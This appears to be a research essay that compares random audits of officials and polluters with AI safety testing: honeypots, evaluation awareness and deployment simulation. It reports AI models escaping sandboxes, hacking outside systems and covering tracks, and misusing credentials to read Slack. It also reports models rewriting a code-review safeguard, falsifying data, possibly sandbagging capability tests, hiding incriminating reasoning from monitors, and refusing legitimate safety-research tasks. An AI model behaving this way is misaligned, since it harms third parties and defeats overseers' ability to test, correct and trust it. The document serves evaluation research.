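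Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who respond to incentives but are still willing to steal. Voters kept the mayors who had done well on the audit, but a good result turned out to be poor evidence of how a mayor would behave later. AI developers worry about this kind of selection effect.

Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, unlike Puerto Rican ones, couldn't anticipate their audits. That may be why the improvement in Brazil lasted, but the two places also have different courts and elections, so the comparison can't confirm it.

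Air pollution data show the effect of predictable monitoring more directly. Zou's satellite data showed dirtier air outside the published one-day-in-six schedule. The places with the largest gap tended to have a history of penalties and many wood-product factories. These factories often run below full capacity, so they can probably shift work by a day or two more easily than a power station can.

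The Office of Inspector General, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) internal watchdog, revisited the question in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), using data from 2014 to 2020. It found that fine-particle pollution around monitors that run one day in three was about 9% higher on days when they were off. Pollution around daily monitors was about 4% higher on the occasional days when they weren't working. The result was inconclusive for the one-in-six schedule that Zou had studied.

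The office then tested sites one by one, using data from 2016 to 2020, and counted those with a statistically clear difference in either direction.

| Schedule | Sites tested | Dirtier air when the monitor was off | Dirtier air when the monitor was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 609 | 22 | 24 |
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 17 |

Chance alone would make the last two columns roughly equal. They are for the daily monitors, but among the intermittent ones, sites with dirtier air on unmonitored days outnumber the others by nine to one. Weekends can't easily explain this, because monitoring every third day falls equally often on each day of the week.

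The gap could also come from the way pollution was estimated. The estimates came from a model that combined satellite data with weather data and readings from ground monitors. Near a given site, the model may therefore have had better data on days when the monitor was running, and that alone could create a gap. Zou's smaller average gap came from satellite observations without this kind of modelling. The inspector general's analysis also didn't exclude wildfires. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with its Office of Inspector General.

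If the gaps are real, they matter for regulation. Of the 173 sites with dirtier air when the monitor was off, 31 met the legal standard but would breach it if the unmonitored days were counted.

The EPA has agreed to stop posting the schedule online, but this will probably help less than a random schedule would. A technician has to visit each intermittent monitor to collect its filter, and anyone who learns the date of one sample can count forward to the next. State and local agencies, which issue more pollution warnings on monitored days, also still receive the calendar.

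Some of these agencies may not need a calendar, because they run the monitors. Federal rules usually let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors stopped recording when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor, on a fire station in Jersey City, normally delivered 88% of its scheduled readings. On days with a pollution alert, the figure fell by 28 percentage points.

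Mu and colleagues tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. EPA officials suggested that agencies may simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for periods of high pollution. Even so, the record would be missing some of the worst days. Random timing offers little protection if the people being inspected can postpone the inspection.

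### When the inspectors are already in the building

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, carries out their main inspection unannounced, and hospitals can't postpone it. But staff know about the visit as soon as it begins, and they seem to behave differently until it ends.

One comparison covers patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 who were insured by Medicare, the public program that covers most older Americans. Of those admitted during the week of an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The gap was wider in major teaching hospitals, at 5.93% against 6.41%.

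| Hospitals | Deaths, survey weeks | Deaths, other weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points lower | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points lower | 0.03 to 0.74 |

The intervals come close to zero, so the true effect could be very small. Still, hospitals admitted similar numbers of patients with similar illnesses in survey weeks and other weeks, so a change in staff behaviour is the most likely explanation. It's unclear what the staff did differently. Neither the rate of a common hospital infection nor the standard measures of patient safety changed significantly.

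Surveyors can probably still get an accurate view of things that nobody can change in an afternoon, such as the state of the equipment or last month's records, but they can't observe how vigilant staff are when no surveyor is present. We can see the gap in death rates only because hospitals record deaths every week of the year.

### Drawing lots or following suspicions

Inspectors who already have some idea where the problems are may waste most of their visits if they choose at random, and the EPA can make only a few visits. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff chose about 20 data points to examine in detail. The inspector general estimates that the Bay Area agency would have submitted about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years in question.

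The inspector general recommended regular screening with satellites and other independent data, so that staff could follow up on suspicious sites. Its own screening flagged 173 of 877 sites. If the EPA could make only 40 visits, choosing sites at random should reach about eight of the flagged ones, while choosing from the flagged list would let it spend all 40 visits on them.

But the random visits let inspectors estimate how common problems are. If they found real problems at eight of 40 randomly chosen sites, they could estimate that about a fifth of all sites have them. They could infer little about the rest of the country from problems at 40 flagged sites. If inspectors visited only flagged sites, everyone else would also know they were safe as long as they didn't trigger a flag.

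The number of flags depends heavily on how strict the screening is. The office's strict statistical test flagged 151 intermittent sites. An ordinary test would have flagged 230, more than half of all intermittent sites, but some of the additional flags would have been false alarms. A flag is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove that anyone has cheated.

Targeting also needs information that the people under suspicion can't control. Satellites are useful because a factory can't switch them off. The agencies' own explanations for missing readings are much weaker evidence.

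Brazil uses both methods in sequence. The lottery selects towns for audit, and the federal police and prosecutors then use the results to choose their targets. Every town faces some risk of an audit, while the expensive investigations go to towns where there is already evidence of wrongdoing.

### Why some audits worked better than others

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money for the Indonesian roads was missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, and villages that did better on the auditors' administrative checks had less money missing. But most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledgers properly, and 38% had broken the rules on tendering. A missing receipt is suspicious but seldom enough to convict anyone, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway.

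The more likely punishment was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. This worked best on village heads who faced an election within two years. In their villages, Olken estimates that an audit cut missing spending to about 6%. In Brazil, the threat came mostly from the courts, and legal action rose mainly in towns with their own judicial district.

Olken also sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Missing wages did fall, by 14 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because workers came to demand their own pay. Theft of sand and rock, which hurt the village as a whole rather than any one person, went on as before.

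Lazear's formula treats a larger fine and a more likely check as interchangeable, and the Brazilian model partly supports this for mayors in their last term. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce corruption by an estimated 9.8% overall, while raising the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 9.3% among second-term mayors. The same increase in audit risk would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors, presumably because audits also inform the voters they still need. These figures come from simulations, and those for audit risk depend on how firmly the researchers assumed mayors held their initial beliefs.

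An experiment in Brazil also tested the effect of audit frequency directly. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later, which raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. According to Avis and colleagues, the economists Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

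Penalties and frequency explain much of the deterrence, but whether a check measures ordinary behaviour depends more on what evidence remains from before it. Brazilian auditors examine money that a town spent before anyone knew the town would be drawn for an audit. Olken's villagers knew that researchers were studying the project, but nobody had told them that engineers would dig up the road, and by then it was too late to change how much rock had gone into it. The 28% missing in ordinary villages is therefore a reasonable estimate of what officials took when they thought an audit unlikely, if the test roads gave the right allowance for waste. The 19% missing in the other villages shows what officials took when they knew that auditors were coming, but it doesn't show how they would build the next road without an audit.

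## Can planted tests catch an AI that recognises tests?

A honeypot evaluation shows testers only what the model did in a situation they staged. Unlike the audits in Brazil and Indonesia, it gives them no evidence from before the check. How much they can infer about the model's behaviour elsewhere depends largely on whether it noticed the staging and, if so, how it responded.

### How a honeypot evaluation works

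OpenAI built one of these tests after its agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. They had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking puzzles in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

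OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the follow-up. The testers designed it around the behaviour that worried them, attacking computers outside the assigned task. They chose the hardest ExploitGym problems, so that honest attempts would nearly always fail. Then they planted a second flag in a nearby system outside the assignment. Stealing it took about as much work as solving one of the easier problems, so a model was unlikely to do it by accident. They ran each model many times and counted the runs in which it attacked that system.

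GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned puzzle honestly in 1.3% of runs. Waiting to see the same behaviour in ordinary use would have taken much longer and left real victims.

Randomising such tests can help. If testers scatter honeypots among ordinary tasks, a model can't use the order of tasks to tell which are honeypots. If they vary the names, files and wording, a giveaway in one version may be missing from the next, so repeated passes are stronger evidence of good behaviour. Testers can also change one detail at a time and see how it affects the model's behaviour.

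A tax office that audits at random selects from real returns, whereas a honeypot is a task someone invented. If the model can detect the difference between invented and real tasks, random timing won't hide it.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three behaviours, and a model may show one without the others. It may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, it may mention unprompted that it might be in a test, or it may act differently because it suspects a test. Only the third can make a test result misleading, and it is the hardest to measure.

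Most work on the first ability starts from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), in which Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 examples from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. They scored each model by its chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the 0.92 people scored.

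Some of this skill is only familiarity with how benchmark questions usually look. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried 37 smaller models with publicly available weights on chats from the same collection. Twenty-four did better than chance at recognising tests, and the best scored 0.714. On prompts where a formal, exam-like layout no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to chance. Ordinary post-training to follow instructions improved recognition more than extra size did.

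A better-made test should therefore be harder to spot, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which one AI model tests another by playing the human user and making up the software tools' responses. Earlier versions had sometimes given the tested model suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs. The institute reduced this problem by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

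To check the result, the researchers took records of their own staff using Claude Code, had an AI model summarise each task, and ran the summaries through the staged version. This gave them real and staged sessions of similar work. They then showed three Claude models one real and one staged session, in random order, and asked which was the test. Two did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.5 Preview), was right 62% of the time.

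However, when the staged task offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, all three models could usually distinguish those sessions from the staff's ordinary coding.

The institute also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test on their own during the sabotage scenarios.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning first | Mentioned a possible test, with reasoning first |
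|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet it was slightly better at recognising them when asked. Judging awareness by mentions alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. A mention also doesn't mean much by itself, since models often raised the possibility of a test and then acted as though the situation were real.

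The measured rate of test recognition depends on which attempts are counted. The model that stages the test can rewind the conversation and try something else if the tested model appears to recognise the test. Counting only the final attempts gives a lower rate, but in some of those the staging model may have missed the signs of recognition. Souly and colleagues therefore reported several figures, including an average over all attempts.

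### Recent models voice more suspicion

In about 13% of the cases described in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it suspected a test, or refused to answer for that reason, much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 also reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than previous models. The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

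Newer OpenAI models also voice awareness of being tested more often. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6%. In November, OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

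GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour from a model so aware of being tested were not substantial evidence either way.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. If *a* is the share of test runs in which it is suspicious and *m* is the rate of misbehaviour that testers measure, the real rate is *m*/(1 − *a*). For a measured rate of 0.17%, which is 17 in 10,000, this gives:

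| Share of test runs in which the model is suspicious | Rate of misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |

If Astra suspected a test in half of all runs, roughly the share in which it voiced suspicion at its highest setting, its true rate of misbehaviour could be at most double the measured rate. Even then, it would do far better than its predecessor. The result would be seriously misleading only if Astra suspected a test in nearly every run and usually didn't say so.

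A model might realistically suspect that it is being tested without saying so. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. So if models voice suspicion less often in future, the tests may have become more convincing, or the models may only have stopped mentioning their suspicion.

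### When the task itself gives the test away

Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the setting and suspicion caused by the task. Testers can fix problems in the setting, such as an odd file name or a tool that returns nonsense. But some tasks are unusual in themselves, such as helping to change another model's values or choosing the monitor that will watch over a company's AI traffic. The researchers found that when models explained why they called the sabotage scenarios tests, they often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the work, a clue that adding realistic detail would not remove.

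This is a particular problem for honeypots, because the behaviours that matter most tend to involve rare opportunities. A model that has seen a lot of ordinary coding but hardly ever a chance to interfere with its own successor could reasonably suspect that such a chance is a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't automatically ruin the test, though. If a real opportunity to misbehave looks just like the staged one, the model should be equally suspicious of both. A cashier who assumes that head office sent every customer who overpays will also give the right change to real customers who overpay. The cashier may be honest partly because of the suspicion, but a test would still correctly predict what they do at the till.

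The argument works only if real and staged opportunities look the same, and the institute could show this only for ordinary coding. It had no records of models being offered real chances to sabotage safety research, so it compared the staged chances with everyday work. That comparison can't show whether the models distinguished the two by the task alone or also by flaws in the setting that a real case wouldn't have.

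The institute found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a few sessions, but the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to help with safety research, for example because they objected to making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

Two refusals during real use are a small piece of evidence that the behaviour seen in the tests also occurs outside them, though they can't establish how often. While preparing the study, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text that included descriptions of the scenarios. It refused, saying that it did not want to assist with research involving deception. It also initially refused to help another researcher, who was working on a way to make models say, during tests, that they were in real use.

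### Does suspicion improve behaviour?

The best-known experiment on this point is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training material. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested. Altering the models' reasoning to show more awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, and altering it to show less made them more common. So part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests, though the researchers could not say how much.

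Anthropic has studied this question by altering a model's internal activity. That activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a pattern in it that goes with a concept, such as "this is fake". They can then weaken that pattern while the model works, which they call steering. If the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, weakening the pattern should make its behaviour worse.

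Transformer reports that weakening Sonnet 4.5's patterns for fake or suspicious content greatly reduced its remarks about tests and, in some cases, increased misbehaviour. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained only part of its improvement over them. The company suspects that the model wasn't trying to fool anyone and that recognising a test simply brought its ethical principles to mind, but the result would mislead a developer either way.

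Anthropic later repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the results, reports that the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but that the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. If that is right, the correction may need to be much larger for some tests than for others. The digest also describes a case in which a readout of the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised an adversarial safety evaluation, but the model appeared to refuse for ethical reasons rather than because it had recognised the test.

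Steering also provides imperfect evidence, because a pattern for "suspicious content" probably helps a model recognise suspicious requests as well as suspicious tests. Weakening that pattern may lead the model to help a criminal because it no longer detects anything wrong with the request, regardless of whether it recognises a test. That could account for some of the extra cooperation with misuse.

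OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's reasoning. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model seems to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another AI model judges this from the text, so its verdict can't establish what caused the behaviour. OpenAI suggests treating a test with a lot of metagaming much like one whose questions have leaked into training.

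Its honeypot test produced a good deal of metagaming. Astra's seems to have been mostly about whether the puzzle was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. Yet Sol still attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs. A planted test can therefore catch a model that recognises tests, as long as that recognition doesn't reliably change what the model does.

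Astra's zero could still reflect either a real improvement or recognition of the test. The test was new, and OpenAI did not build training exercises to match it, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. That favours a real improvement. But a model that suspects a puzzle is impossible has some reason to wonder what the testers are really looking for.

Anthropic's tests of whether models escape from a sandbox, a closed computing environment, are similarly ambiguous. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 is also one of the two models that voiced the most suspicion. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic also draws on training records, internal use,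 outside testers and studies of the model's internal activity. That seems wise, because the fall in escapes shows little on its own.

### Suspicion can also make behaviour worse

A model that thinks a situation isn't real may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem steered several open models towards and away from awareness of tests. This significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. They warn that some models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real-world consequences. A test would make such a model's real behaviour look worse than it is.

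Nayan and colleagues tested this on 35 open models with 200 harmful requests, introduced in several ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. That fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better when tested. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, in one case by 30 percentage points.

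Most of the effects were smaller, and only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a statistically clear change. In a separate experiment on one small model, describing a task as hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance barely changed because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Across models, the measures of awareness and its effects were mostly unrelated. The one strong exception was that models better at spotting tests were less resistant to changes in framing. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a high score for recognising tests means a model's safety results are inflated by a similar amount.

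Accidents are the strongest reason to worry about models that treat everything as simulated. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, and attributed its greater uncertainty to the recent disclosures.

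These incidents were honeypots in reverse, real situations that looked like tests. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested should have behaved well in them. The incidents also weaken the case for dismissing an attack in a staged test on the grounds that the model had said it was all fake. A model that is wrong about this can do the same thing to a real company.

One accident happened at the UK institute itself in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test. The institute then replayed the scenario in several versions and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target belonged to a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although, when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

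This suggests that a mistaken belief in the simulation wasn't the whole explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can read that a target is real without believing it, and in the replay that disbelief would have been correct. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

The institute ran a related simulation on GPT-6 Astra, reported in OpenAI's card. Given a hard cybersecurity puzzle and apparent internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500, so unclear instructions accounted for most of the attacks, but not all. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out genuine mistakes in it.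 If it attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. The institute doesn't yet know whether this is the case, and notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also distort measurements of its abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi guesses that the model sensed the evaluation and held back, perhaps not deliberately. One outside group found large improvements in the same area, which fits that guess but also fits ordinary differences between tests. Developers use such scores to decide how much protection a model needs, so scores that are too low could lead them to provide too little.

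### Replaying the inspection

Human inspectors can't do most of what the UK institute did after its accident. A hospital surveyor who finds a careless ward can't send the staff back to that morning, change one sentence in their instructions and watch again. Testers can do this with a model hundreds of times, and because the model normally keeps no memory between runs, repeated tests don't make it wary, as they would the staff. The comparison between 60 attacks and two is useful even if Astra suspected a simulation throughout, because both sets of runs were simulated and the difference probably came from the instructions.

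Testers can also look inside the model. Through steering, they can do something close to turning off its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, though this may turn off other things as well. A restaurant inspector can't do the same to a cook. Internal evidence is most useful when the model's words reveal least. If readouts found no sign of suspicion and weakening the relevant patterns changed nothing, a clean honeypot result would deserve considerably more trust.

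A model can learn about tests in training and carry what it learns into every later run. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns for fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. A general sense of when something looks staged would still work if testers changed the names and files, and could make even a new honeypot easier to spot. Every copy of the model would have this skill, whereas restaurant staff who learn to recognise their local inspector don't pass it on to every other restaurant in the country.

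Developers can slow this down by writing tests after training has finished and keeping them out of the next round of training. OpenAI wrote a test after training to measure whether models respect warnings, such as a message denying access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's result shows OpenAI a fault that still needs fixing. But if OpenAI fixes it in the obvious way, by training the next model on similar situations, a score of zero on the same test would be much harder to believe.

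## Does checking samples of an AI's real use work better than invented tests?

Developers hold records of millions of real conversations. They can draw a random sample after the model has replied, when it can no longer change its answers. This is the closest of all the checks on AI to Brazil's audit lottery, where auditors examined money that towns had already spent.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model has few, if any, real user conversations with it to check. OpenAI addresses this with deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model continue them. The user's messages are real, but the new reply goes to a grader and never reaches the user, so the method falls between a random audit and an invented test.

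### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
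4. Fix a list of misbehaviours and the instructions for an AI grader, then count how often each one occurs. If the grader finds 20 lies in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Only the last step is a true random audit. It comes too late to prevent the first bad replies, but the developer can use it to judge how far to trust the next forecast.

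The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from helping with violent crime to falsely telling users that work was going on in the background. For privacy, they used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and "temporary" chats. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could be missing some of the worst requests.

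### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI usually compares models on a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts predicted it correctly in seven.

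The gap slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed, so the prompts predicted no change. Nine of the 13 cases were also retrospective. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Still, the extremism result shows a weakness of the older method, because the rate in actual use did change and a test that no model fails can't detect that.

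The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted only about as well as assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. This advantage is of limited use because a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

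Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were very good and some were badly wrong. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
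| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Anyone relying on the old rates would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools. But for the last two behaviours, the simulation predicted a fall and their rates rose. The overall score gives common behaviours the most weight, so the error on made-up facts cancelled out the success on lying about tools.

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was about 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from the replay rather than from changes in what users were asking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from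 the live service, a difference they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect replay the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

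There is less evidence that the automated audit can find new misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. But this was one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

### Do models notice the replay?

Real conversations rarely look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 where transcripts came from, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests. It did so for only 5.38% of real conversations and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it recognized the traditional tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with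 schoolwork.

Models also seldom brought up testing on their own in real or replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 remarked that someone might be testing its alignment in about one in 5,500 real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of traditional alignment tests. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever reasoned about graders or monitors in replayed conversations but did so much more in some invented tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

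So there is much less reason here for the usual worry that the model behaved well because it had spotted the test, though some reason remains. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter explained that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Both happen in real use too, but a poor simulation could easily make them more frequent.

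### Simulating the tools

An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. A replay of the task has to supply the result of each call. Developers often couldn't rebuild every outside system as it was at the time, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second AI model invent the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

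The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original session, so that a repeated request could get the same answer as before. They also gave it a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses from the same tools, and read-only access to some network services. The judge now chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. This particular judge couldn't tell the difference after the researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge's instructions, but a more capable model might.

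GPT-6 Astra may be such a model. Before its release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, acting as judge, mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of its simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, and Astra often mentions tests in general, so the higher rate may have little to do with flaws in the simulation. OpenAI considers the judge's verdict the better evidence, but Astra may have detected cues that Sol missed.

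Astra also looked worse in the simulation than in the honeypot test, where it made no attacks. In the replayed coding tasks, serious misbehaviour fell only by about half, from 73 flagged sessions with Sol to 34 with Astra. OpenAI counts misbehaviour as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object.

In one of these sessions, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another, the user wanted an emergency change, so Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Astra was flagged for searching for passwords and keys more often than Sol was.

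The two results are compatible because hard hacking puzzles and office work offer different temptations. But a reader who saw only the honeypot result could easily have concluded that Astra had stopped overstepping its instructions. The improvement in the replay doesn't seem to depend on Astra saying it suspected a test, since Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags in tasks where neither model showed any sign of suspicion.

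### Can outsiders do the same?

Only the developer has recent private conversations. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) assembled it by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three recent models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That seems surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two models.

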